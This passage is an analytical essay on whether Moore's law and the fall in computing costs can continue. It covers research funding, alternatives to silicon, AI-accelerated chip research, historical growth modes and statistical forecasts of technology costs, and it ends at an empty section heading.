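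Moore doubted that this could last. In 1986 chips accounted for about 0.1 per cent of world output, and he calculated that if the trend continued they would reach 1 per cent by 2005, 10 per cent by 2025 and all of it by the middle of the century. He said he would be surprised if they got much above 1 per cent, and concluded that the pace of progress would come to depend on money. So far he has been right about the share. The industry's revenue is reaching $1 trillion in 2026, four years ahead of schedule (Hutcheson, 2026, *How chips got to $1T*), which is about 0.8 per cent of world output of roughly $120 trillion.

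The share has still grown eightfold in 40 years. Another eightfold increase would take it to between 6 and 7 per cent, which is hard to imagine but not impossible if AI takes over much of the world's work. A third eightfold increase would take it past half of all output.

Limited funding may already be contributing to the slowdown. American chip companies' spending grew by 6.4 per cent a year between 2001 and 2024. If graduate pay rose by 3.3 per cent a year, as it did in Nintil's figures for 1995 to 2015, the number of researchers that money could hire grew by only about 3 per cent a year, compared with about 7 per cent a year for Bloom and colleagues' 18-fold rise in researchers. The comparison is imperfect because much of the leading-edge manufacturing moved to Taiwan and South Korea in this period.

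To see what would happen if budgets stopped growing altogether, we can use a model that Nintil writes out:

growth rate = α × S × A^(−β)

Here A is the number of transistors on a chip, S is research effort, α is a constant, and β measures how quickly progress gets harder. An 18-fold rise in effort over 21.5 doublings implies a β of about 0.19. If S stays fixed from a point when the number of transistors is doubling every two years, the number t years later is (1 + 0.067t)^5.2 times the starting number.

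| Years after budgets stop growing | Transistors if effort keeps rising 7% a year | Transistors if effort stays level | Doubling time by then, if level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 times | 14 times | 3.3 years |
| 20 | 1,000 times | 80 times | 4.7 years |
| 30 | 33,000 times | 300 times | 6 years |
| 100 | 10¹⁵ times | 38,000 times | 15 years |

In this model, progress continues after spending stops growing, but it soon falls far behind the trend. With Bloom and colleagues' lowest estimate, the 8-fold rise, the figure after 30 years is about 600 instead of 300. The model leaves out physical limits and assumes that difficulty will rise as smoothly as it did on average in the past.

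It also implies that keeping up the old rate for a century would require research effort to grow about 830-fold. American chip companies spent $62.7 billion on R&D in 2024, and 830 times that is $52 trillion, or 43 per cent of world output. On the 8-fold estimate, effort would have to grow about 126-fold, to $8 trillion, or 7 per cent of world output. Rising incomes wouldn't make this much more affordable, because researchers' pay tends to rise too. If chip research settled at a fixed share of the economy, research effort could grow only as fast as the workforce. If the workforce grew by 1 per cent a year, transistor counts would eventually double about every 13 years, unless AI or something else made research much cheaper.

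### Why computing could still get cheaper

These figures concern transistors, and the trend in price-performance might be easier to sustain. Manufacturing contributed only a small part of the thousandfold gain that Nvidia's Bill Dally described, and redesigning a chip costs far less than building a factory. But that gain came while sales were booming, and designers also need revenue to pay for their work.

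Prices could also fall a good deal. TSMC often spends 40 to 60 per cent of its revenue on research and capital investment. If it stopped developing new processes and ran its existing factories for longer, it could eventually charge about half as much and still cover its other costs. Competition would push it to do so, because rivals would have time to catch up once its technology stopped advancing. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75 per cent, so it could cut prices by up to a further factor of four. Even if every other supplier also halved its prices and Nvidia gave up its whole margin, buyers would get only eight times as much computing per dollar. This one-time gain would equal three doublings, or six years of progress at the old rate.

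A stall in sales would also take years to affect the chips being sold. Manufacturers invest in a new process long before they know who will buy the chips it makes, so chips that go on sale in 2030 depend largely on research and factories that companies are paying for now. The surge in revenue from AI may therefore speed up manufacturing in the early 2030s even if the boom has ended by then. Governments might also replace some of the lost funding, as the United States has begun to do by taking a stake in Intel.

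## Could the trend return to its old rate, or exceed it?

The trend could return to its old rate or exceed it, probably by different routes. The old rate could return if new hardware replaced silicon, as silicon replaced vacuum tubes. As of 2026, no candidate is close to replacing silicon. The best ones beat GPUs mainly on energy, which is only about a tenth of the cost of computing. Growth faster than the old rate is more likely to come from AI systems that do chip research. Past returns to chip research have been high enough that these systems could accelerate progress, but factories and equipment take years to build.

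### Four replacements

Hernandez told 80,000 Hours that Moore's law might return to its old speed because engineers had kept finding something new when an old technology stopped improving. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had made the same argument at length in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), which counted five technologies that had been used for computing since the 1890 US census: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Each followed an S-curve, and as one levelled off, the next took over. In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil gives the vacuum tube as an example. Engineers shrank tubes until they could not make them any smaller and still keep the vacuum, then switched to transistors, which work in a completely different way.

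Four replacements are a small sample. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard method for such samples, puts the probability of another success after n successes in a row at (n + 1)/(n + 2). That makes a fifth timely replacement 83 per cent likely, and four more in a row 56 per cent likely. These figures are too high because they leave out the trends that ended, such as clock speed, which stalled in the mid-2000s and has not returned to its earlier growth in the twenty years since.

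Each of the four technologies before the integrated circuit also had a working successor before it had matured. Engineers invented the transistor in 1947, five years before a vacuum-tube computer predicted Eisenhower's election on television, and the integrated circuit in about 1958, when transistor computers were still new. The integrated circuit has now lasted about as long as the four earlier technologies combined.

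In 2001 Kurzweil thought the sixth technology would obviously be three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes. He expected them to take over when Moore's law ended, by 2019. He was roughly right about the slowdown. Manufacturers now stack memory and plan to stack transistors, but nanotubes have not replaced silicon, and heat limits how many layers can work at once. We could call stacking or GPUs the sixth technology, but if any large improvement counts as a replacement, the pattern of one technology replacing another can hardly fail, and we can learn little from it about growth rates.

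### Why silicon is hard to displace

Ordinary silicon keeps improving while new kinds of hardware are being developed, the same problem that made most specialised chips a poor investment. If a new kind of hardware takes ten years to develop and silicon's price-performance doubles every two years, the new hardware needs 32 times the price-performance of today's silicon just to match the silicon available by then.

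This barrier is lower if silicon improves more slowly. By Bill Dally's figures, manufacturing alone has recently doubled computing power only about every seven and a half years. If designers ran out of other improvements, a challenger with ten years of development ahead of it would need to be only 2.5 times better than today's chips. A slowdown might therefore allow a successor to replace silicon, and price-performance would stagnate for a decade or two before recovering. This is close to what Hernandez meant by an aberration.

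But a challenger also has to match silicon's scale. The transistor's inventors were competing with machines that contained thousands of vacuum tubes. A replacement for today's transistor has to work reliably with hundreds of billions on each chip. Its makers also have to compete with factories that cost $10–20 billion and many years of software written for GPUs.

Most challengers promise lower energy use, which would save little money. An H100 that used no electricity would provide only 10 per cent more computing per dollar, or about three months of progress at the old rate. Efficiency is worth more where power is scarce or where heat limits a chip's speed. Even then, a new chip must be cheap enough per operation to make using the spare power worthwhile.

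### The candidates in 2026

The table compares some of the best-documented alternatives with two Nvidia GPUs. The optical figures come from *Metadevices that compute* (2026) and *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (2025), and the figures for HERMES and Loihi 2 come from Katti and colleagues.

| Chip | Type | Trillion operations per second | Trillion operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
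| H100, 16-bit | GPU | 990 | 1.4 |
| H100, 8-bit | GPU | 1,980 | 2.8 |
| Rubin, 4-bit | GPU | 35,000 | 15 |
| Four-core photonic processor (2025) | Optical | 65.5 | 0.84 |
| PACE (2025) | Optical | 8.2 | 2.4 |
| HERMES, low-precision mode | Analogue | 63 | 9.8 |
| Loihi 2 | Neuromorphic | 34 | 15 |

The rows are only roughly comparable. *Metadevices that compute* notes that the optical chips' developers count operations differently, use different precisions and include different parts of the system, so a higher ratio does not prove an advantage on a real task. For instance, PACE's figure includes its lasers and would be 4.2 without them.

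Optical chips send light through a mesh of tiny interferometers, which split and recombine beams so that the light coming out represents the input numbers multiplied by a matrix. The multiplication itself takes very little energy. Most of the energy goes into converting digital numbers to light and back. A mesh that holds an N × N matrix does N² multiplications with N conversions at the input and N at the output, or N/2 multiplications per conversion. That is 64 for the four-core processor, whose meshes are 128 × 128, and 32 for PACE, whose mesh is 64 × 64.

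Larger matrices therefore save energy, as does keeping the same matrix in place for many inputs. *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (2026) modelled complete systems and found that conversion and modulation use most of the energy unless each of these steps serves many calculations. For language models, the saving comes mainly with large models that handle many requests at once, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

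The 2025 processors run real AI programs. The four-core one labelled the small photographs in a standard test set with 86.4 per cent accuracy, judged film reviews with 83.2 per cent accuracy and played Atari games. But about 30 such processors would be needed to match the number of 8-bit operations an H100 performs. Optical components are also large, and they cannot shrink far below the wavelength of the light they carry. PACE has about 16,000 of them, while an H100 has 80 billion transistors.

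Sending many colours of light through the same component at once would get around this. *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)*, a blog essay, considers optical computing the most promising contender because parts that cost ten times as much might carry a hundred times as much information. So far, most of the money has gone into moving data between chips. Lightmatter, which had raised $850 million by October 2025, is developing an optical processor, but nearly all its recent products connect ordinary chips to each other. Those products could ease the bandwidth shortage that limits GPUs, but silicon would still do the arithmetic.

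Analogue chips avoid fetching data from memory by calculating inside it. IBM's research chip HERMES stores each of a neural network's weights as the electrical conductance of a memory cell. Applying a voltage to a cell performs a multiplication, because the current that flows equals the voltage times the conductance. The currents from many cells then add up on a shared wire. In its low-precision mode, HERMES does about three and a half times as many operations per joule as an H100 does at 8 bits, but in its high-precision mode it does slightly fewer than the H100. Its cells vary from one to the next and hold too few weights for their size, and it too needs converters between analogue and digital signals.

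Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain by sending signals only when something happens. Intel's Loihi 2 is the most efficient chip in the table, tied with Rubin at 4 bits. Katti and colleagues think such chips suit drones, robots and sensors, which may have only a few watts of power, and one Loihi chip has steered an insect-sized drone. But the spiking networks they run are hard to train, the software tools are immature, and few commercial tasks suit them. Although Katti and colleagues favour the technology, they do not expect data centres to run racks of neuromorphic chips alongside Nvidia's GPUs soon.

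These chips look worse on area, which is a rough guide to manufacturing cost. Per square millimetre, an H100 does more than twice as many 8-bit operations per second as Loihi 2 and over five times as many as HERMES, though IBM made HERMES on a 14 nm process and it would improve on a newer one. Placing memory next to the processing circuits on a digital chip is a less radical idea and may get further. IBM's NorthPole does this and is up to five times as energy-efficient as an H100 on vision tasks. But it is made of ordinary silicon, and the gain looks like one of Hernandez's offsets.

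Superconducting circuits lose no energy to resistance but have to be very cold. At 4 kelvin, even a perfect refrigerator uses 74 joules to remove each joule of heat, so a superconducting chip saves energy only if it uses less than about a 75th as much as a room-temperature chip. *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* adds that the components are larger than transistors and that earlier attempts have failed. These objections are qualitative and would matter less if somebody built a large processor that worked. Component size is the most serious of them because it keeps the hardware expensive, however little energy it uses.

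Reversible computers, which avoid the Landauer limit, have the most room to improve. They are also the least urgent for a buyer on Earth today, because they save energy by using more hardware, and hardware costs more than energy. According to the same essay, they make more sense in space, where energy is expensive and heat is hard to get rid of. They could become important once chips are cheap and electricity makes up most of the cost, which might be decades away.

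A successor to silicon can restore the old rate only if it keeps improving that fast after it arrives. At one doubling every two years, a chip ten times better than silicon that then stopped improving would add less than seven years of progress. Optical chips could improve by using more colours of light and larger meshes, and analogue chips by packing in more memory cells, but nobody has shown that either can keep up that pace for decades. None of these technologies seems likely to take over general AI computing before the late 2030s.

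### The curve that bends upwards

Kurzweil expected more than a return to the old rate. He plotted 49 machines from the twentieth century on a scale where steady exponential growth makes a straight line, and found that the points curved upwards. By his reckoning, computing per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. He fitted a formula for the calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

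calculations per second = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

This is a double exponential, in which the growth rate grows exponentially. Its implied doubling time falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 in 1950, 1.2 in 2000 and 0.9 in 2023.

A 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, revived the idea. It fitted a curve by eye to Kurzweil's plot and added one point, a $270 AMD graphics card. The fit gave a doubling time of 0.93 years, and its author expected computing to become roughly 1,000 times cheaper by 2030, compared with ten times on an ordinary exponential. The post argued that studies finding doubling times of two or three years had measured only GPUs, at a time when their S-curve was flattening, and that a new technology could bring progress back to the long-run curve.

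The thousandfold figure doesn't follow from the fit. Doubling every 0.93 years for seven years gives about 180-fold, and Kurzweil's formula gives about 260-fold because its doubling time keeps shrinking. A thousandfold gain would need a doubling every 0.7 years. The author called the numbers rough, though, and said in the comments that they would expect at least a hundredfold gain. The growth rate that Epoch AI measured for AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025 would give about 17-fold over seven years.

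One commenter asked whether the model would have predicted past progress if fitted earlier. Another saw no theoretical reason for a double exponential and pointed to the limits on transistor size and energy. The author replied that the price of a chip can fall even if the chip gets no faster. That is true, but the larger forecast would need very steep price cuts. If chips became ten times faster by 2030, their price would still have to fall by 99 per cent to make computing a thousand times cheaper.

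The most damaging reply came from an AI researcher who used to design chips. Using Wikipedia's list of the cheapest hardware of each period, the researcher found that the first hundredfold gain in computing per dollar after 1997 took six years, the next took nine, and the one after that took eleven. The doubling time had lengthened from 0.9 years to about 1.7, whereas the curve predicts that it should shorten.

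Older data don't clearly support a smooth acceleration either. AI Impacts reports that in an early version of Nordhaus's study, performance per dollar grew by less than 30 per cent a year in the 1960s and 1970s and by about 80 per cent a year after 1980. When Nagy and colleagues compared how well four curves fit the data, Kurzweil's double exponential came third, behind two joined exponentials and a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but the differences between these three were too small to rank them reliably. All these curves nearly coincide over the years with data and diverge greatly afterwards, so a good fit to the past is weak evidence for which one to extend.

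We can now check Kurzweil's formula against chips he had not seen. For 2026 it gives 1.1×10¹⁷ calculations per second for $1,000. He assumed that computers would be doing the simple calculations that neural networks need, so it is fair to use Rubin's 4-bit speed of 3.5×10¹⁶ calculations per second. To match the formula, a Rubin GPU would have to cost about $320 in 2001 dollars, or roughly $600 today. Even if it cost only as much as an H100 did in 2023, it would be 50 times too expensive, or five or six years behind the formula. At its 16-bit speed, it would be eight or nine years behind.

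A delay of that size is reasonable for a forecast made 25 years ahead, and a prediction of stagnation would have been much less accurate. But chips have been falling further behind the formula, which implies a 770-fold gain per dollar from 2016 to 2025. The actual gain between Nvidia's P100 and its GB300 was about 150-fold comparing 16-bit operations on the old chip with 4-bit operations on the new one, and 24-fold using 16 bits on both. Progress was fast, but the doubling time did not keep shrinking.

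### Computers that help to design computers

Kurzweil's curve did come with a mechanism, which is more interesting than the fit. Engineers use today's computers to design the next ones. *transcending moores law* (2009), a blog post by the investor Steve Jurvetson, also describes this loop, in which each generation of machines runs better design software and better controls for the factory. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), Kurzweil turned it into equations. Let V be computing power per dollar, W the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and N the resources that people devote to computing. He assumed that

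V = c₁ × W and dW/dt = c₂ × N × V

If N is constant, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to itself, which gives an ordinary exponential. If N also grows exponentially, the growth rate keeps rising, which gives the double exponential.

These equations make the growth rate proportional to N, which doesn't fit the history of chips. If they were right, the 18-fold rise in research effort that Bloom and colleagues found would have had transistor counts doubling about every six weeks by 2014, instead of every two years. Engineers in 2014 had vastly better computers than engineers in 1971, but each contributed less to the growth rate, so the help from better tools did not make up for the increasing difficulty of the work.

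AI might change this by replacing researchers instead of giving them better tools. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI systems write better AI software. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the thinking now done by researchers at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and the better chips then run more and better AI researchers. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more factories and more chips. Price-performance depends mainly on the chip-technology loop, but the chip-production loop could also lower prices, even without better chips, if robots made factories much cheaper to build.

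A feedback loop speeds up if doubling the research input more than doubles the output, because each doubling of output then supplies enough extra research to make the next one come sooner. Forethought estimates that each doubling of hardware research has historically brought about five doublings of FLOP/s per dollar. Bloom and colleagues' data give almost the same figure for transistors. Research effort rose 18-fold, or 4.2 doublings, while the transistor count doubled 21.5 times, or 5.2 times for each doubling of effort. The finding that chip research became 18 times harder is therefore also evidence that AI could make it accelerate. The trend was hard to keep up because the number of human researchers can't double every few years, but the number of AI researchers could.

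To see how much this matters, we can extend the last section's model, in which growth equals α × S × A^(−β) and β is 0.19. Suppose that AI can do a share s of the research, and that the amount of AI research a fixed budget buys rises in proportion to computing per dollar, A. The other inputs, including human staff, laboratories and test wafers, stay constant. Research effort S is then proportional to A^s, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(s − 0.19). The table starts from a growth rate that, if constant, would double computing per dollar every two years.

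| Share of research that AI does | Time for the first doubling | Time for the fifth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 years | 3.6 years |
| 19 per cent | 2 years | 2 years |
| 50 per cent | 1.8 years | 9 months |
| All of it | 1.5 years | 2 months |

AI would need to do only about a fifth of the research to maintain the old rate on a flat research budget. If AI does more, progress speeds up, and in the last row computing becomes infinitely cheap in under four years. That is impossible, so the model must leave out a lot.

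The model leaves out that thinking cannot always replace experiments. It assumes that more thinking can partly make up for a shortage of test wafers, but a new manufacturing process has to go through hundreds of physical steps before anyone knows whether it works, and even a thousand brilliant AI engineers would have to wait for the result. If such tests cause most of the delay, the table's last two rows are far too optimistic. Forethought accepts that the returns to thinking alone are lower than five, but still thinks they are probably above one. It estimates a chance of about 65 per cent that the chip-technology loop would accelerate by itself, and about 75 per cent that software and chip technology together would. These estimates, which it calls very rough, leave out regulation and conflict.

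The model also leaves out delays. A better chip can't help with research until a factory has made it and somebody has installed it. Forethought estimates that training a new AI model takes about three months, that putting new technology into existing factories and making a stock of chips takes many months, and that building new factories takes years. With any fixed delay, the model no longer reaches infinity, because today's AI researchers run on chips made before the latest improvements.

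The delays also differ within chip research. A factory can often start making a new design at once, but a new lithography machine has to be built and installed before it can be used, and discoveries in basic materials take longer still. This order is a problem for Hernandez's trend because AI could speed up design first, where many of the recent gains are running out. Engineers have been able to repeatedly make transistors smaller and cheaper, but those improvements depend on the equipment that takes longest to introduce.

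Forethought describes several possible scenarios. In the gradual one, AI progress continues at about the pace of the early 2020s until robots are building factories, and only then accelerates. In the rapid one, software improves so much within months that the resulting AI systems find ways to shorten the delays in making chips. For the very long run, Forethought notes that a pair of fruit flies can produce about 200 adults in eight days, so physical things that compute can multiply far faster than factories do now. It concedes that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software, and that making flexible computers may take longer.

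Even a fast loop cannot raise the physical limit on chip efficiency. Forethought estimates that efficiency could rise about a millionfold before it reaches the Landauer limit. That is about 20 doublings, so if efficiency doubled every year, chips would reach the limit in about 20 years.

### What AI has done for chips so far

AI's measured contribution to hardware is still small compared with these scenarios. Google has used AlphaChip, a machine-learning system, to arrange the circuit blocks on several generations of its TPU chips, though outside researchers have disputed how much better it is than existing methods. In 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose and test changes to code, had removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to assign jobs to Google's computers, which recovered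 about 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity, equal to about a week of progress at the old rate.

These examples mainly show that the loop exists. In them, AI improved parts of a design that people had already optimised, which is far less than developing a manufacturing process. AI systems have become much more capable since 2025, so their contribution is probably growing, but a chip that engineers began designing in 2026 may not go on sale until 2028 or later.

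It may be hard to tell in advance whether the loop will take off. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds no consensus on whether progress would accelerate or level off as AI does more AI research. It warns that new data may not settle the disagreement, because people on different sides hold different assumptions about how the research works. Chips offer a clearer sequence to watch than software. If AI is speeding up hardware research, the time from the start of a design to a finished chip should shorten first. Transistor density should start rising faster only some years later, when new equipment reaches the factories.

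## Is the exponential a short episode, and how far ahead can it be trusted?

On the scale of human history the exponential is almost certainly a short episode, because nothing physical can double every two years for long. But this doesn't settle the more useful question of when it will end. Growth that began in the 1940s could end in 2040 or in 2140. Both would look brief from the year 4000, but the extra century of doubling every two years would add a factor of about 10¹⁵. Past prices can support a forecast for a decade or two, but not for a century. At ten years, the forecast could be off by up to about tenfold in either direction.

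### Growth that has to stop

On Nordhaus's figures, the cost of a calculation hardly fell before the 1940s. Some eighty years of rapid doubling followed. If ordinary chips kept doubling their efficiency at the old rate, they would reach the thermodynamic limit by the early 2080s at the latest. The whole period of growth would then have lasted about 140 years, less than 3 per cent of the time since people began to write. Moore accepted that exponential growth must end, and gave a talk in 2003 titled "No Exponential Is Forever: but 'Forever' Can Be Delayed!", which is listed in the references of the Computer History Museum's *Moore's Law@50*.

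Holden Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* makes the same argument about the whole economy. Growth of 2 per cent a year is only a couple of centuries old, though it feels normal. If it continued for another 8,200 years, the economy would be 3×10⁷⁰ times its present size. The galaxy has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. At its old rate, price-performance would grow by the same factor in about 470 years.

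In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky answered readers who objected that people might keep getting richer through better things instead of more things. That objection doesn't apply to computing, because an operation is a physical event. If a dollar buys 10⁷⁰ times as many operations, some machine has to carry them all out.

The Roots of Progress' *Exponential growth is the baseline* defends the opposite expectation, partly because many past exponentials lasted a long time. One of its main examples is Moore's law itself, so that example can't help settle how long Moore's law will last.

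Karnofsky also considers two alternatives to growth levelling off, a collapse after some catastrophe and an explosion in which growth first becomes much faster. The best-known argument for the explosion is the economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which fits two million years of estimated world output with three successive exponentials, each faster than the last.

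| Mode | Became dominant | Doubling time of output | Doublings it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 8.9 |
| Farming | about 4900 BC | 909 years | 7.6 |
| Industry | 2020 | 6.3 years | over 9.2 so far |

The date for industry looks odd because Hanson let the modes overlap. He combined the output of an old mode, x, with that of a new one, y, as

output = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

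If a is 1, the two add up. The switch is sudden when a is large and very gradual when a is near zero. His best fit for a was 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for industry, which made farms more productive while it grew. The industrial mode therefore began to speed up growth long before it provided most of the output.

Each new mode grew more than a hundred times faster than the last. If another followed the pattern, the economy would double every one to two weeks. Hanson's estimates of when this might start depend on what he assumed the modes have in common. Some ranged from 2067 to 2120, but others were 1976 and 1996, which had already passed without a new mode beginning. When he refitted the model using only data up to 1900, it predicted that output would grow 22-fold in the twentieth century. Output actually grew 37-fold, and the model fell short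 mainly because it put the industrial transition 40 years too late. The model also rests on only two transitions, and Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* leaves open whether history contains separate modes or one continuous acceleration.

Hanson writes that a process growing much faster than the economy around it nearly always slows down when the size of the economy starts to limit it. Very rarely, it transforms the economy so thoroughly that everything else speeds up to match. He thought it suggestive that computer hardware had been doubling every year or two for decades. Chip sales have so far reached only about 0.8 per cent of world output, so neither outcome has happened yet.

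A faster mode would make the exponential steeper but shorter, though. About 23 doublings of efficiency separate today's chips from the Landauer limit, if each operation erases 20 bits. Those doublings would take 47 years at the old rate, but only one year if efficiency doubled every 2.3 weeks. Hanson also expected a faster mode to be brief. Even a relatively slow new mode, with output doubling every two years for 20 doublings, would be over in forty years.

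David Roodman's work for Open Philanthropy somewhat supports Hernandez's reading of the aberration. Roodman grants that Moore's law is getting more expensive to maintain, but notes that earlier slowdowns in history each ended in a burst of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment. He does not claim to know whether the current slowdown will end the same way.

### The speed record

The trend in aircraft speed records correctly forecast spaceflight, then failed completely. *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, by Kevin Kelly in The Technium, describes how the US Air Force's research office charted the records in 1953, starting with the Wright brothers. The Air Force wanted to know which aircraft to fund, because a new type took decades to design and deliver. The record had reached 60 kilometres per hour by 1905, passed 1,000 in 1947 and stood at 1,215 by the end of 1953. According to the writer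 Damien Broderick, whom Kelly quotes, the chart implied that machines could reach orbital speed within four years and the Moon soon afterwards. Hardly anyone believed this was possible before 2000, but the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957 and Americans landed on the Moon in 1969.

A plain exponential would not have given that answer. The speed record doubled about every 11 years between 1905 and 1953. Orbital speed, roughly 28,000 kilometres per hour, was another four and a half doublings above the 1953 record, so at that pace it would have been reached in about 2003. Broderick writes of "curves and metacurves", so the planners presumably extended an acceleration as well as a trend. Their success is therefore evidence for extrapolating across a change of technology, from aeroplanes to rockets, but not for extending a plain exponential.

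The human speed record has not risen appreciably since 1969, when Apollo astronauts returned from the Moon at nearly 40,000 kilometres per hour. If it had kept doubling every 11 years, it would now be about 1.4 million kilometres per hour.

Kelly's explanation is based on energy. An object moving twice as fast has four times the kinetic energy, and the increase is steeper for rockets. With a given engine, doubling the final speed squares the ratio of fuelled weight to empty weight, so a rocket that needed a ratio of 10 needs 100. When Kelly looked for technologies whose performance was growing exponentially, he found that they all worked on a very small scale, with bits, photons or genes, and that they doubled every 8 to 30 months. Making such things smaller saves energy and material, while making vehicles bigger or faster uses more. Moore used to joke that an airliner that had improved like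 a chip would be the size of a shoebox, though it would cost $500 and circle the Earth in 20 minutes.

This explains well why computing outlasted the speed record, but it is no longer reassuring, because the benefit depended on Dennard scaling, which has failed. Chipmakers have since gotten much of their extra speed by using more electricity, which makes computing more like aviation than it used to be.

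Kelly also drew the line between the two groups too sharply. He thought that solar panels, although also made of silicon, were not improving exponentially. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, found that they were. The price of a solar module fell by about 10 per cent a year from 1980, and by a factor of 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. Many industrial chemicals have also fallen in price exponentially, at 5 or 10 per cent a year, so computing was exceptional in how fast it improved.

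Trends can also end because people want something else. The length of American railway track doubled about every decade until 1890. At that rate there would have been hundreds of millions of kilometres by 1990, but there were fewer than 400,000. Americans kept travelling further each year, but by road and then by air. Similarly, buyers of digital cameras lost interest in extra pixels after about a decade. Computing shows no sign of this yet, since customers were paying more to rent a three-year-old chip in 2026 than a year earlier.

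Predictions that Moore's law was about to end also have a poor record. IBM scientists predicted in 1978 and again in 1988 that it would last ten more years, and Moore expected it to end at 250 nanometres, which the industry passed in 1997. The later predictions that Kelly reports have been more accurate. In 2009 Len Jelinek predicted that the law would stop driving chip manufacturing after 2014, close to the time when progress in ordinary processors and supercomputers slowed. The early failures don't make later predictions wrong, because even if the law does end, every prediction that it would end sooner will have failed.

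### Technology costs as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond replaced such anecdotes with a statistical test. They treated the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift:

log cost next year = log cost this year + drift + noise

In a random walk with drift, the cost changes each year by an average amount, the drift, plus a random shock, the noise. A shock is permanent, because next year's change starts from wherever this year's cost ended up. Analysts more often draw a straight line through the data and assume that costs will return to it after a bad year. Random-walk forecasts turned out to be more accurate, especially over short periods.

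The model also gives the size of the forecast error. If K is the typical size of a yearly shock, and the forecaster estimates the drift from m past changes, then the variance of the error τ years ahead is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from new shocks, which partly cancel each other out. The second comes from a small error in the estimated drift, whose effect grows every year. The forecast error therefore grows roughly with the square root of time at first, and later in proportion to time. Farmer and Lafond also found that good years tend to follow good years, and bad years tend to follow bad ones. Allowing for this makes the long-range errors about 37 per cent larger.

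To test the formula, they collected cost data on 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 that had clearly improved. From each past date, they used the previous five yearly changes to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with what happened. The errors grew with the length of the forecast almost exactly as the formula predicts, once they had chosen the strength of the year-to-year correlation to fit. Beyond 11 years, there were signs that progress tended to be slower than forecast.

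The transistor data cover 38 years. Over that period, the cost fell by 50 per cent a year in logarithmic terms, halving every 1.4 years, with yearly shocks of about 24 per cent. The table shows the formula's results for these numbers. The last column uses the same margin of error but centres it on Hernandez's old rate.

| Years ahead | Margin of error (95 per cent) | Improvement in transistor cost | Improvement at the old rate |
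|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 10-fold either way | 16 to 1,400 | 3 to 300 |
| 30 | about 110-fold | 29,000 to 370 million | 290 to 3.7 million |
| 100 | about 240,000-fold | 2×10¹⁶ to 10²⁷ | 5×10⁹ to 3×10²⁰ |

A tenfold error in either direction is already large at ten years. If a forecast assumes the old rate, computing power per dollar could grow anywhere from a little over threefold to 300-fold in a decade.

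The years since 2005 offer a rough check, although the data cover the cost of calculations and the model was fitted to the cost of transistors. The formula allows an improvement of about 300-fold to 220,000-fold over the 18 years from 2007. Nvidia's datacentre chips improved about 730-fold per dollar at 16 bits, which is within that range, though some of the gain came from halving the precision. Ordinary processors did far worse. Their computing per dollar rose only about tenfold between 2005 and 2022 on Coyle and Hampton's average, while the bottom of the formula's range for that period was about 200-fold. A forecaster who relied on the formula would not have expected such a large slowdown after the end of Dennard scaling.

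Part of the problem is that Farmer and Lafond chose technologies by whether they had improved over their whole history, so their sample could have left out some that improved for a while and then got worse. The technologies they excluded include nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. Their sample includes some sharp changes of trend, and they argue that such breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasts unreliable in general. But someone interested in computing needs a forecast of one particular trend, which has already had a large break.

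The century row deserves even less trust. Farmer and Lafond limited their main test to 20 years, and their results barely changed when they included every possible horizon up to 73 years. But only one of their 53 series, the price of American milk, was long enough to test beyond 34 years. They also mention evidence that computing's growth rate has changed over the long run, which suggests that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less.

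### What past noise cannot reveal

The formula measures how much a trend has fluctuated, and a ceiling need not cause any fluctuation until the technology is close to it. Suppose that improvement in transistor costs followed a logistic S-curve and had reached a tenth of its ceiling. The rate of improvement would have slowed by a tenth, from 0.50 to 0.45 a year in logarithmic terms. With yearly shocks of 0.24, an analyst would need about 92 years of data at the new rate to be confident that it had changed, but the technology would be halfway to its ceiling in less than four and a half years.

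At today's electricity price, the Landauer limit caps the improvement in ordinary chips' operations per dollar at a factor of about 10⁸. The bottom of the century forecast's 95 per cent range is 5×10⁹ at the old rate, and far higher at the transistor rate. The model therefore gives almost no probability to the only outcomes that are physically possible without reversible computing or much cheaper energy. A wider margin of error would not solve this, because past prices contain no information about the limits set by atoms and heat.

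Data on production provides only a limited check on forecasts from Moore's law. Under Wright's law, cost depends on production instead of the date, falling by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when Moore's law produces a large error, Wright's law usually produces a similar one in the same direction. Production has mostly grown exponentially, so the two methods give much the same forecast until production growth changes.

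### Forecasts against the prices of 2026

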